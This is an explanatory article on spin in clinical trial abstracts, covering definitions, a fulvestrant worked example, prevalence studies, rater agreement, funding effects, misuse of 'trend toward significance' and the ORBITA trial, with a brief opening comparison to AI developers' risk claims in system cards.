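# Spin in Clinical Trial Summaries and in AI Developers' Risk Statements

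## What is spin in a summary of a clinical trial?

Spin in a clinical trial report is writing that makes the results look more favourable than the data support. Researchers who study medical publishing borrowed the term from politics and public relations, and they apply it above all to the abstract, the short summary at the start of a journal article. Doctors often read only the abstract, sometimes because the full article is behind a paywall. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that clinicians are 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than a full article.

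AI developers also summarize tests of their own products, in documents they call system cards. Some say there that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" to people who want to cause mass harm, meaning no important help beyond what those people could get from other resources, such as the internet. A developer has an interest in that result, much as a drug company has an interest in a successful trial, so readers have the same reason to check whether the developer claims more than the data support.

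### How a trial arrives at its result

In the simplest randomized trial, researchers split patients into two groups at random, give one group the new treatment and the other a comparator, such as an older drug or a placebo, and then measure how both groups fare. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, the treatment is probably the cause if they differ at the end by more than chance can easily explain.

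A treatment can affect patients in many ways, including how long they live, how much pain they feel and what side effects they have. Before the trial starts, the researchers therefore name one result by which to judge it, the primary outcome. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the handbook to the main international checklist for reporting trials, defines it as the outcome that matters most to patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the answer. Researchers also use it to work out how many patients they need. The other results they plan to measure are secondary outcomes. They may also repeat the comparison within a subgroup, such as women or patients over 65.

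Researchers calculate a p-value to judge whether chance could have produced a difference between treatments. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the treatments did not truly differ. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05 and non-significant otherwise. A big enough trial can produce a small p-value even for a trivial effect, so readers need the estimated effect and its confidence interval to judge size. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Researchers usually give a 95% interval, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in about 95 of 100 similar studies.

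It matters a great deal that researchers choose the primary outcome in advance, because testing more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing and researchers test one outcome at the conventional 5% significance level, they still have a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the drug's favour, since half of the false positives point towards harm. With *k* independent outcomes, the chance of at least one falsely favourable result is 1 − 0.975^*k*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), puts that at about 5% for two outcomes, 7% for three and 22% for ten. The risk rises less when the outcomes are correlated, but every extra subgroup, dose or time point the researchers examine adds another chance of a false positive.

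A significant result that someone picked out after seeing the data is weak evidence, even if the calculation is correct. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme in a single test, but the reader is seeing the best of several. Hopewell and colleagues cite evidence that the outcomes in published medical articles often differ from those researchers had registered beforehand, frequently in a direction that favours significant results.

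### The definition, and why it leaves motive out

The first systematic study of spin in medicine, Boutron and colleagues' *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), defined spin as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive, to highlight" a benefit from the new treatment although the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or to draw readers' attention away from non-significant results. They examined only trials with a non-significant primary outcome. These were a sensible place to look because an honest summary of such a trial is easy to state: the researchers did not show the benefit they set out to show. They found spin in the abstract conclusions of 42 of the 72 reports they examined.

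The phrase "whatever their motive" lets people identify spin without having to establish why an author wrote it. Boutron and Ravaud (2018) argue in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* that it is almost impossible to tell whether an author misunderstood the statistics, copied a habit of the field, slanted the text unconsciously or meant to mislead. Two people checking an article for spin can compare a sentence with a confidence interval and agree that the sentence is stronger than the interval supports, but they have no comparable way to agree about the author's motive. The motive also makes no difference to a doctor who comes away with the wrong idea about a drug.

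The definition is still a little awkward, since "to highlight" sounds like a purpose. It works best as a description of how the wording affects a reader. Although the definition leaves out motive, Boutron and Ravaud add that spin often favours the author's financial, intellectual or academic interests. Spin also doesn't require a false statement, and every number in a spun abstract can be correct.

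### The forms that spin takes

Boutron and colleagues checked the title, abstract and main text separately, and the typical form of spin differs between parts of an article. Authors have to give figures in a results section, so they mostly spin it by selecting what to present. They can say little about the primary outcome and emphasise a secondary outcome or subgroup that reached significance. They can analyse a modified set of patients, for instance by leaving out those who stopped treatment. Or they can report that patients on the new treatment improved from the start of the trial to the end. This within-group comparison loses the advantage of having a second group, because people often get better anyway and the comparator group may have improved just as much.

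In a conclusion, the claim itself is the spin. Authors may treat a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are equivalent, or recommend a treatment as beneficial without mentioning that it failed on the primary outcome.

The equivalence claim is easier to miss because it sounds modest. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from heart surgery. A study of 352 patients described mortality as "statistically similar" with mechanical and biological replacement valves. Survival at 20 years was 69.3% with the mechanical valves and 56.6% with the biological ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (a comparison of death rates, where 1 means no difference) ran from 0.79 to 1.86. An interval that wide is compatible with a serious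 difference between the valves.

Lazarus and colleagues built their classification for studies that do not assign patients at random, and it covers more kinds of spin than the 2010 scheme. One addition concerns harms. One paper said patients tolerated a switch of medication well, when 45 of 116 had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment. Another addition is causal language. A paper on ten patients, studied before and after treatment with no comparison group, said an antiviral drug "resulted in complete resolution" of an eye infection, though that design cannot separate the drug's effect from whatever else happened in the meantime. In a randomized trial, causal language about the comparison between the groups is usually legitimate because patients were assigned at random. A third addition is extrapolation, which means stretching a result to patients, treatments or outcomes that were not studied,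 or going straight to advice for doctors. A paper on 109 patients advised, "One should not hesitate to perform an osteotomy in difficult cases."

The list also includes hype, such as "excellent" results or "a trend toward significance". Even when a result is statistically significant, a summary can spin it by treating significance as importance. One team reported a significantly greater improvement in patients who had switched from a particular schizophrenia drug, but the difference was 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 7.

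Lazarus and colleagues also graded the spin in each abstract's conclusion. They called it low if the authors expressed uncertainty and recommended further trials, moderate if they expressed some uncertainty or recommended further trials, and high if they did neither. The scale measures hedging rather than how far a claim departs from the data, so a wild claim with both hedges would count as lower spin than a slight exaggeration with neither.

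### One abstract, with and without spin

An example from breast cancer shows how several of these forms can appear in one paragraph. In *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole*, Osborne, Pippen and colleagues (2002) compared a new hormone-blocking drug, fulvestrant, with another, anastrozole, in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome was time to progression, or how long patients went before the cancer advanced again.

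Boutron and colleagues (2014) later used the abstract as test material in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They collected 30 abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes and spin in the text, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They kept each new version within 25 words of the original's length. In both versions, they replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers could not rely on existing beliefs about a drug. Yun and colleagues print both versions of the breast cancer abstract side by side. Apart from the masked names, the version with spin is essentially the published abstract.

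| Item | As published | Rewritten without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression (primary outcome) | "as effective as"; hazard ratio 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14), p = 0.43 | "not more effective than"; same figures |
| Time to treatment failure | Absent | 4.6 v 3.3 months; hazard ratio 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19), p = 0.69 |
| Deaths | Absent | 35.4% v 33.5% |
| Tumour response rate | 17.5% in both groups | Same |
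| "Clinical benefit" rate | 42.2% v 36.1%, p = 0.26 | Absent |
| Duration of response, responders only | 19.0 v 10.8 months | Absent |
| Duration of response, all patients | Ratio 1.35 (1.10 to 1.67), p < 0.01 | Same |
| Side effects | Both drugs "well tolerated" | Same |
| Conclusion | "at least as effective", with outcomes "slightly favoring" fulvestrant; an "additional treatment option" | "not more effective" |

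*Where the table compares two figures, fulvestrant comes first.*

The first sentence about the primary outcome claims equivalence. A hazard ratio of 0.92 means that the cancer progressed at a rate 8% lower with fulvestrant, but the interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher. "As effective as" describes only one possibility in that range. To support the claim, researchers would have to set in advance how much worse a drug could be and still count as equally good, and the abstract mentions no such limit. The median times, 5.4 months against 3.4, look more impressive than the hazard ratio, but they compare only the time by which half of each group had progressed. Both versions of the abstract include them.

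The next few sentences of the abstract report results selectively. The response rate, a secondary outcome, was about the same in both groups. Osborne and colleagues then reported a "clinical benefit" rate, which also counts patients whose disease stayed stable for at least 24 weeks. This rate favoured fulvestrant, but not significantly, and it is not among the secondary outcomes listed in the abstract. The most striking contrast in the abstract, 19.0 months of response against 10.8, applies only to patients whose tumours responded, who were 17.5% of the 400, or about 70 women. This subgroup comparison can mislead because the researchers could identify the responders only after treatment had begun, so randomly assigning the 400 women did not ensure that the responders in the two groups were comparable.

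The rewritten abstract rightly keeps the only significant efficacy result, duration of response across all patients. A secondary outcome like this one becomes spin when authors give it too much weight. The published abstract reports it but omits two less flattering results, time to treatment failure and deaths, which the 2014 team put back in. Lazarus and colleagues would call the omission selective reporting.

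The conclusion goes further than the results. It changes "as effective as" to "at least as effective", which rules out fulvestrant being worse, although the interval does not. The remark that outcomes slightly favoured fulvestrant rests on secondary results, and the conclusion omits that the primary outcome showed no significant difference. The last sentence recommends fulvestrant as an additional option for patients. This recommendation was not reckless, since the FDA had approved the drug that April, partly on the evidence of this trial. Still, the conclusion includes no statement of uncertainty and no call for further trials, so the level of spin is high on the Lazarus scale.

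The rewritten version also has flaws. "Not more effective" is a stronger claim than an interval extending down to 0.74 supports. Both versions also use the phrase "well tolerated" without a count of side effects, so readers can't check it.

None of this counts against fulvestrant as a medicine. A later trial, FALCON, tested it at 500 mg, twice the 2002 dose, in 462 women who had never had hormone treatment. Women on fulvestrant went significantly longer without their disease progressing than those on anastrozole, according to *FDA Greenlights Fulvestrant Monotherapy for Expanded Use in Advanced Breast Cancer* in Pharmacy Times. But the 2002 wording still went beyond what Osborne and colleagues could know from their own data.

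## How common is spin in trial abstracts, and how far can the counts be trusted?

The fulvestrant abstract is a single case, and someone looking for a bad abstract could find one in any field. To measure how common spin is, researchers collect every trial that meets set criteria, such as all heart trials published in certain journals over three years. Two people then check each report against a list of types of spin.

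In a 2010 study, Boutron and colleagues were the first to measure how common spin is. They screened 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and kept the 72 that clearly named a primary outcome and found no significant difference on it. Researchers often call such a trial negative or failed, although the treatment may still work.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin, of 72 | 95% confidence interval |
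|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18.0%) | 10.0% to 28.9% |
| Abstract, results | 27 (37.5%) | 26.4% to 49.7% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58.3%) | 46.1% to 69.8% |
| Main text, results | 21 (29.2%) | 19.0% to 41.1% |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43.1%) | 31.4% to 55.3% |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50.0%) | 38.0% to 62.0% |

Spin was most common in the abstract's conclusion, the part a hurried doctor is most likely to read. In 17 of the 72 reports, the conclusion discussed only the treatment's effectiveness. The confidence intervals are wide because the sample is small.

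### Later counts

Other teams have since looked for spin in individual medical fields. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) and *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* (Roberts) both cover heart trials. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison, Roberts and colleagues, 2019) covers mental health, and *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) covers allergy.

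Two newer studies include successful trials as well as failed ones. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) covered treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026), whose title gives its result, covered robotic devices that help patients relearn movement.

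| Study | Sample | What counted as spin | Share with spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues | 72 failed trials, all fields | 2010 definition, abstract | 68% |
| Khan and colleagues | 93 failed heart trials | 2010 definition, abstract | 57% |
| Jellison and colleagues | 116 failed psychiatry and psychology trials | 2010 definition, title and abstract | 56% |
| Hamdan and colleagues | 66 failed allergy and immunology trials | Close to the 2010 definition, title and abstract | 53% |
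| Roberts | 66 failed heart trials | 2010 definition, title and abstract | 27% |
| Singstock and colleagues | 71 myeloma trials, failed or not | Any practice that overstates benefit or plays down bad news | 35% |
| Tier and colleagues | 160 robotic physiotherapy trials, failed or not | Any of seven faults in the abstract | 97% |

*The 68% is the share of abstracts with spin in any part, as Roberts reports it.*

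Four of the five counts that cover only failed trials fall between 53% and 68%. Older studies found similar rates. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin from across medicine. Five measurements covered the abstracts of failed trials that had set out to show one treatment was better than another. The median share of abstracts with spin was 60.5%, and the range was 40% to 68%. Across trials of every design and result, the range was 9.7% to 83.6%.

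Chiu and colleagues searched the literature only up to November 2016. A later team published a plan to pool the findings of existing reviews (*Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature*), but does not seem to have published results. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, 2026) cite spin rates of 47% to 71% for failed trials, depending on the field.

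### How authors do it

Stressing a secondary outcome is one of the most common methods of spin. Hamdan and colleagues found 84 instances of spin in the allergy trials they reviewed, and 31 relied on a significant secondary outcome. Khan and colleagues reviewed heart trials and found spin in the results section of 38 abstracts, of which 13 focused on secondary outcomes, 10 on subgroups and 8 on improvement within one group.

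Researchers running myeloma trials routinely measure how long patients go without the cancer progressing, how far it shrinks and how much of it remains detectable. These measures tend to change together, so a trial can miss its primary outcome and still produce several encouraging results to emphasise. Of the 25 myeloma reports with spin, 20 used optimistic language, 12 emphasised secondary outcomes and 6 emphasised subgroups. Five claimed without support that treatments were equivalent, 5 attributed the poor result to the trial's design and 3 left out outcomes selectively. Singstock and colleagues found more than one method in 11 of the 25, most often optimistic language paired with an emphasis on secondary outcomes or subgroups.

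In some fields, the most common form of spin is to claim that the two treatments in a failed trial are equally good. Chiu and colleagues list seven studies that found this. The review *Spin in dental publications* also reports it as the most common form in abstract conclusions.

### Two counts of heart trials

The gap between Roberts's 27% and Khan's 57% for heart trials is hard to explain. Both quote the same definition, and Roberts's ten journals include all six of Khan's. Roberts took trials from 2017 and Khan from 2015 to 2017, so the samples probably share many trials. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals don't overlap, running from about 18% to 39% for Roberts and from 47% to 67% for Khan.

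The two teams' figures differed most for the results sections of abstracts, where Khan's raters found spin in 41% and Roberts's in 11%. For conclusions, the figures were 48% and 24%. This suggests Khan's raters were stricter. Almost every abstract reports some secondary outcomes, so raters have to decide when reporting them becomes emphasising them. Khan and colleagues also counted mild cases. They graded the spin in 41 abstract conclusions and put 30 in the lowest grade, which could include conclusions that acknowledged the non-significant primary outcome. Only 5 of their 93 abstracts (5%) had high spin in the conclusion, compared with 30% across the studies that Chiu and colleagues combined.

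Strictness may not fully explain why Roberts and Khan got different numbers from the same definition. Roberts and a co-author, Vassar, also worked on the psychiatry study, which used that definition too and found spin in 56% of abstracts. The samples also differed in part, as Roberts added four journals and Khan left out pilot studies, early-phase trials and trials with more than two groups.

### What produced the 97%

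Tier and colleagues used a checklist of seven faults and counted an abstract as spun if it had any of them. One fault, failing to mention adverse events, appeared in 90% of the abstracts. An abstract could therefore report its primary outcome honestly and still count as spun.

That item inflates the total less than it might seem to, because 130 of the 160 abstracts had at least two faults. At least 81% would therefore still count if the team ignored adverse events. The second most common fault, at 77%, was clearly serious. The authors presented a non-significant primary outcome as a sign that the robot worked, usually by reporting that patients on the robot improved during the trial, although they had not improved significantly more than the comparison group.

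Other rules also raised the figure. More than a quarter of the trials named no primary outcome, and for these Tier and colleagues treated every outcome as primary. Some trials therefore had 16 or more primary outcomes, too many to report properly in a 250-word abstract. Tier and colleagues concede that they may have applied the checklist too strictly.

Pilot trials show how much the definition of spin matters. Researchers run a pilot to find out whether a larger trial is practical, and *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* counts it as spin when a report stresses the treatment's benefits rather than feasibility. By that standard, 88% of 147 pilot trials in hip and knee replacement had spin. At the low end, MDedge (2023) reported that 21% of 150 trials of treatments for traumatic brain injury had spin.

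### Successful trials

Most studies of spin leave out successful trials, so a figure such as 57% does not describe medical abstracts in general. Of the 229 heart trials that met Khan and colleagues' design criteria, only 93 had non-significant primary outcomes. Chiu and colleagues found only two measurements of spin, 10% and 23%, in abstracts of superiority trials that had not been chosen because they had failed.

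In the myeloma study, spin appeared in 14 of 22 failed trials (64%) and 9 of 46 successful ones (20%). After Singstock and colleagues adjusted for funding, trial phase, journal and whether the report explained its sample size, the odds of spin in successful trials were 0.15 times those in failed trials. The interval around this estimate ran from 0.03 to 0.70, so the true difference could be anywhere from modest to very large.

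*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to look for spin in the abstracts of 529 randomized psychiatry trials from three leading journals, regardless of their results. The model flagged 43.5% as having possible or probable spin. Perlis had first tested it on the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment, where it flagged every spun version but also 9% of the clean ones. If its false-positive rate were the same in psychiatry, the true figure would be nearer 38%.

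Perlis also found that spin became less common between 2013 and 2023, with the odds falling by about 8% per year of publication. Tier and colleagues found no such trend in robotics.

### How well raters agree

Two raters who guessed would still agree some of the time, so a raw percentage of agreement makes them look better than they are. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

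κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of abstracts the raters agreed on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would have agreed on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each rater calls half of the abstracts spun. They would agree on half by chance, so if they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

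Khan and colleagues report kappas from 0.64 to 0.79 for different parts of an article, and Hamdan and colleagues report 0.67. Researchers conventionally call these values substantial. But when about half the abstracts contain spin, a kappa of 0.67 means the raters disagreed on roughly one abstract in six before discussing their ratings.

For the robotics checklist, agreement between raters (kappa) ranged from 0.10 to 0.78. Raters agreed most on whether an abstract mentioned adverse events, which takes little judgement. They agreed much less on whether authors had oversold a non-significant result (0.35) or recommended a treatment without an effect large enough to matter (0.28). They could not decide whether phrases such as "seems promising" amounted to a recommendation. The finding that 77% of abstracts oversold the result therefore depends on a judgement about which two trained raters often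 disagreed.

The lowest value, 0.10, is partly an artefact of the formula. It is for an item about leaving out results that favoured the comparison group, and the raters agreed on 92.5% of abstracts. But the item was irrelevant to almost every trial, so two people could agree that often by ticking "not relevant" nearly every time.

Even a high kappa shows only that two people with the same training apply the rules alike. Another team might classify the same abstracts differently, as the heart trials suggest. Chiu and colleagues also found that 23 of 34 studies used their own data collection form. Only 2 of the 34 hid the author, funder or journal from the raters, so a rater who expected companies to spin their results could have judged their abstracts more harshly.

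Software would at least apply one standard to every abstract, but its accuracy depends on the model and the instructions. When Yun and colleagues gave a range of language models the cancer abstracts that Perlis used, accuracy averaged only 67%, against 50% for guessing, and varied widely between models. Ajdovec and colleagues tested a narrower task, judging whether the outcome in an article matched the trial's primary outcome. A vote among three small open models was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs of outcomes. This method would help to catch authors who switch outcomes, but it would miss overstated conclusions. Larger models may well do better.

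People who study spin also have a stake in the result, since a high count makes a more striking paper. *The SSSPIN study* (Bero, Chiu and Grundy, 2019) checked 35 studies of spin and found spin in five.

### Does company money explain it?

Spin is sometimes deliberate. Chiu and colleagues describe internal company emails about trials of the drug gabapentin. In one, with the subject line "spinning Serpell" after a lead investigator, the sender asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs".

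Across many trials, however, the link between spin and industry funding is weak or absent. Chiu and colleagues combined seven studies, covering 1,110 articles, and found that spin was 1.08 times as common in industry-funded work (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but spin could still be a third more common with industry funding. Chiu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that industry studies were "no more likely" to have spin.

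Later studies disagree with one another:

- In psychiatry, the odds of spin were the same with and without industry funding. Only 12 of the 116 trials had such funding, so the interval was very wide, from 0.3 to 3.2.
- In allergy, 13 of 27 industry trials had spin, against 16 of 30 publicly funded ones.
- Khan and colleagues found no significant link in heart trials, either with funding or with the declared conflicts of interest of the first and last authors.
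- Roberts found 6.5 times the odds of spin in industry-funded heart trials, with an interval from 1.2 to 43.6.
- In myeloma, spin was less common with industry or mixed funding (14 of 54 trials) than with nonprofit funding alone (8 of 12).

The result from Roberts is the strongest evidence linking industry funding to spin, but it depends on how trials that named no funder are counted. The odds ratio of 6.5 matches a comparison between 19 industry trials, 8 of them with spin, and 30 trials that named some other funder, 3 of them with spin. That leaves out 17 trials that named no funder, 7 of which had spin. Adding them to the comparison group lowers the ratio to about 2.7. Some of those 17 may have had company money, though, and Khan and colleagues point out that researchers often fail to declare their financial ties.

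Singstock and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the myeloma result. Nonprofit trials are more likely to be too small to detect a benefit, so they fail more often and their authors have more reason to spin. Only 5 of the 12 nonprofit trials met their primary outcome, compared with 30 of the 37 funded by companies alone. Once the team adjusted for trial success and other features, funding was no longer significantly associated with spin.

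### Other explanations

The best-supported predictor of spin is a non-significant primary outcome. In the review by Chiu and colleagues, it was the only factor significantly linked to spin in several studies. Khan and colleagues suggest that academic authors emphasize positive findings because papers in prestigious journals bring promotions and grants, and those journals are more likely to accept positive results. This explanation is plausible, but they describe it as speculation.

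Some authors may write spun abstracts in good faith because they misread their statistics. Robotics researchers, for example, routinely took improvement within one group as proof that a treatment worked. Expertise may reduce spin. Among the myeloma reports, spin appeared in 8 of the 35 that acknowledged a professional medical writer and in 17 of the 36 that did not, although most of the trials with a writer also had company funding.

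Spin may also be more common in some journals than in others. Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 10 of 12 eligible abstracts in *Frontiers in Immunology* but in slightly under half of those in two more highly cited journals. They suggest that peer review varies in rigour, and that reviewers and editors sometimes propose the spin themselves. The difference is worth following up, but 12 abstracts from one journal are too few to support a conclusion about journals in general.

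Lack of space is a weaker excuse for spin. Tier and colleagues found no link between an abstract's length and its number of faults, and the 2014 team removed the spin from its cancer abstracts without changing their length much.

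## Does a non-significant result show a trend, no effect, or neither?

A non-significant result usually shows neither, because it leaves open whether the treatment works. Authors often draw a conclusion anyway. Some write that there was a "trend towards significance", as if the benefit were real and the trial too small to confirm it. Others write that the treatment had no effect.

### "A trend towards significance"

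The statistician Matthew Hankins collected hundreds of phrases that authors have used for results just short of significance. The StatsChat blog post *Verging on a borderline trend* (2014) gives the start of his list, including "a barely detectable statistically significant difference" (p = 0.073) and "a clear, strong trend" (p = 0.09).

In *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years* (2022), Otte, Vinkers and colleagues searched the full text of the trial reports for 505 phrases from the list. They found that 49,134 reports (8.65%) contained at least one. The most common phrases were "marginally significant" and "all but significant". The overall share barely changed between 1990 and 2020, but "failed to reach statistical significance" became rarer and "an increasing trend" became about five times as common.

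The 8.65% figure is rough. The software searched for exact matches, so it missed wording not on the list. It probably also counted some phrases that did not describe statistical significance, since "an increasing trend" can describe blood pressure that rose over several visits. When Otte and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found 11,926 p-values printed just after a phrase. The median was 0.06, and 68% were between 0.05 and 0.15, so most of the phrases did describe results that narrowly missed significance. But the team could not tell whether a phrase referred to the primary outcome or a minor one.

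Rates vary between fields. Velde, van Heteren and colleagues (2021), in *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, found this kind of language in 15 of 87 reports (17%). *The trends for the “trend toward significance” in the pediatric literature* cites misuse of "trend" in 3.4% of articles in anaesthesia journals and 8.7% in major oncology journals. In children's medicine, misuse became less common between 2010–11 and 2020–21.

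"Trend" is the wrong word because a trend requires several results in the same direction, and a comparison gives only one p-value. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* points out that nobody describes p = 0.04 as trending towards non-significance. Authors who write "trend" are predicting that the result would have become significant with more patients.

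Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014), in *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, calculated how often that prediction would fail. They took the effect a trial had estimated, with its uncertainty, and imagined that the researchers recruited more patients and analysed everyone together. They made almost no assumption about the true effect beyond what the trial itself suggested. Their calculation comes down to one formula for the chance that the p-value gets worse:

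Φ(−*z*(√(1 + *f*) − 1) / √*f*)

Here *z* is the original difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation), *f* is the amount of new data as a fraction of the old, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. A p-value of 0.08 corresponds to a *z* of 1.75. The p-value would rise 39% of the time with 10% more data, 35% of the time with 20% more, and 23% of the time even if the researchers doubled the trial's size. With 20% more data, the result would still be non-significant more than half the time.

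The prediction is reasonable, since more data is always more likely to lower the p-value than to raise it, but these figures show that authors have no grounds for treating the outcome as settled. The formula's assumption also favors the prediction. In a field where most new treatments do little, more data would raise the p-value more often than these figures suggest.

Two cases from stroke research show what can happen when researchers do collect more data. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes a trial of surgery for bleeding in the brain. Among 517 patients whose bleeding was near the surface, the odds ratio for a poor outcome was 0.69 (0.47 to 1.01), p = 0.051. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and a value below 1 here favours surgery. A second trial, in 601 such patients, gave an odds ratio of 0.86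 (0.62 to 1.20). Combining the two trials gives 0.78, p = 0.05. The p-value hardly changed even though the amount of data more than doubled, because the estimated benefit shrank.

The other case is piracetam, a drug that appeared to help patients treated within seven hours (p = 0.07). The follow-up trial stopped early because it was unlikely to succeed, and its results remain unpublished. Both leads came from subgroups, though, and a narrowly non-significant result on a primary outcome is a better lead.

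### The case for taking 0.06 seriously

A p-value of 0.06 is still some evidence that a treatment works, because the strength of evidence doesn't change abruptly at 0.05. Wood and colleagues accept that some near misses are "interesting hints" but object to how they are worded. Their method gives a 50% chance of a significant result when repeating a trial that had p = 0.05, and about a 48% chance when repeating one that had p = 0.06. It is therefore inconsistent to accept the first result and dismiss the second.

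The sensible response is to treat both results as weak evidence. An author with a p-value of 0.06 can report the estimate and its interval and say that chance remains a plausible explanation. The defence also gets weaker as the p-value rises and the number of comparisons grows. Singstock and colleagues give the example of a myeloma report that described a subgroup result with p = 0.1 as a "trend to higher response".

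### "No difference"

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is none. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, looked for this mistake in 50 trials that had set out to show that one treatment was better than another but had non-significant primary outcomes. The trials were published between 2017 and 2020 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* or *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

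| Conclusion of the abstract | Trials, of 50 | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between treatments | 28 | "no effect", "did not reduce" |
| Not statistically significant, with no further interpretation | 19 | "did not differ significantly" |
| One treatment preferable | 2 | "results in less severe" bleeding |
| Uncertain | 1 | The interval included the smallest important difference |

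Of the 50 abstracts, 48 reported a confidence interval, which would have allowed a more informative conclusion, but only one used it there. Hemming and colleagues consider it technically correct but uninformative to describe a result only as "not significant", because readers can't tell whether the trial ruled out a useful benefit or was too small to detect one.

Some of the 28 conclusions may have been right. Hemming and colleagues did not check whether each interval excluded important effects, and half of the trials had about 700 patients or more. But only four of the 50 reports gave any justification for a finding of no difference. The classification was also fairly strict, because it put "no evidence of clinical benefit" in the same category as "no effect", although the first phrase is literally true of an inconclusive trial.

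Researchers outside medicine make the same mistake. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 37 of 44 article titles that relied on a non-significant result presented it as showing no effect.

### ORBITA: one result, read both ways

The ORBITA trial tested percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which doctors widen a narrowed heart artery, usually with a small tube called a stent. The patients had stable angina (chest pain on exertion) and were already taking medication for it. Half had the real procedure and half a placebo procedure. The primary outcome was the change in how long they could exercise on a treadmill.

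*Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* (2018) concluded that PCI "did not increase exercise time by more than the effect of a placebo procedure". According to MDedge, exercise time increased by 28.4 seconds after PCI and by 11.8 seconds after the placebo procedure. The difference was 16.6 seconds, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to 42.0 and a p-value of 0.20. The conclusion is wrong about the patients in the trial, whose exercise time did increase by more after PCI, and it goes beyond the data as a claim about PCI in general. Hemming and colleagues point out that the interval included 30 seconds, the benefit the trial was designed to detect.

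A trial's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if the treatment has an effect of a given size. According to slides on the website of SOLACI, a Latin American society of interventional cardiologists, the investigators expected a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary) of 75 seconds and calculated that 200 patients would give them 80% power to detect a 30-second benefit. If the true benefit were 15 seconds, the same design would have only about 29% power. The results were also less precise than planned, with a confidence interval 51 seconds wide instead of about 42, so the power to detect even a 30-second benefit was nearer 64%.

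Some doctors then misread the result as settling the question, and others as a trend towards benefit. Two cardiologists writing in *The Lancet* called the trial "the last nail in the coffin" of the controversy over stents, according to the Lown Institute's *Lown president, cardiologist, reacts to stent controversy*. *Rediscovering the Orbit of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention After ORBITA* predicted that a large enough trial would show significant improvements, "in keeping with trends seen in ORBITA". The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2017), gave a better reading. It described the trial as apparently too small for such a large question, and left open whether a bigger one would have found a modest benefit. In a blog post prompted by the trial, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected to reducing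 everything to one number and expecting it to answer every question (Gelman, 2018).

A second trial has since found a clear benefit, but in different circumstances. In *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*, Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023) asked 301 patients to stop their angina drugs first. PCI then reduced symptoms by more than placebo did and added 59.5 seconds of exercise time. The drugs in the first trial may have left PCI with less to improve, so this doesn't prove that the optimists were right about that trial. But it shows how risky it was to generalize from the first result to stents in general. Even so, Rajkumar and colleagues write that the first trial "found no effect of PCI on exercise time".

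### RIGHT-2: a better reading, in the wrong place

Hemming and colleagues contrast ORBITA with RIGHT-2, a British trial in which paramedics treated 1,149 people with suspected stroke. Patients received either a skin patch containing glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, or a sham patch. Among those who had actually had a stroke or mini-stroke, the odds ratio for a worse outcome with the drug was 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60), p = 0.08. Hemming and colleagues praise the RIGHT-2 authors for explaining what that confidence interval meant, and for an abstract that openly considered whether the result reflected chance or a true effect.

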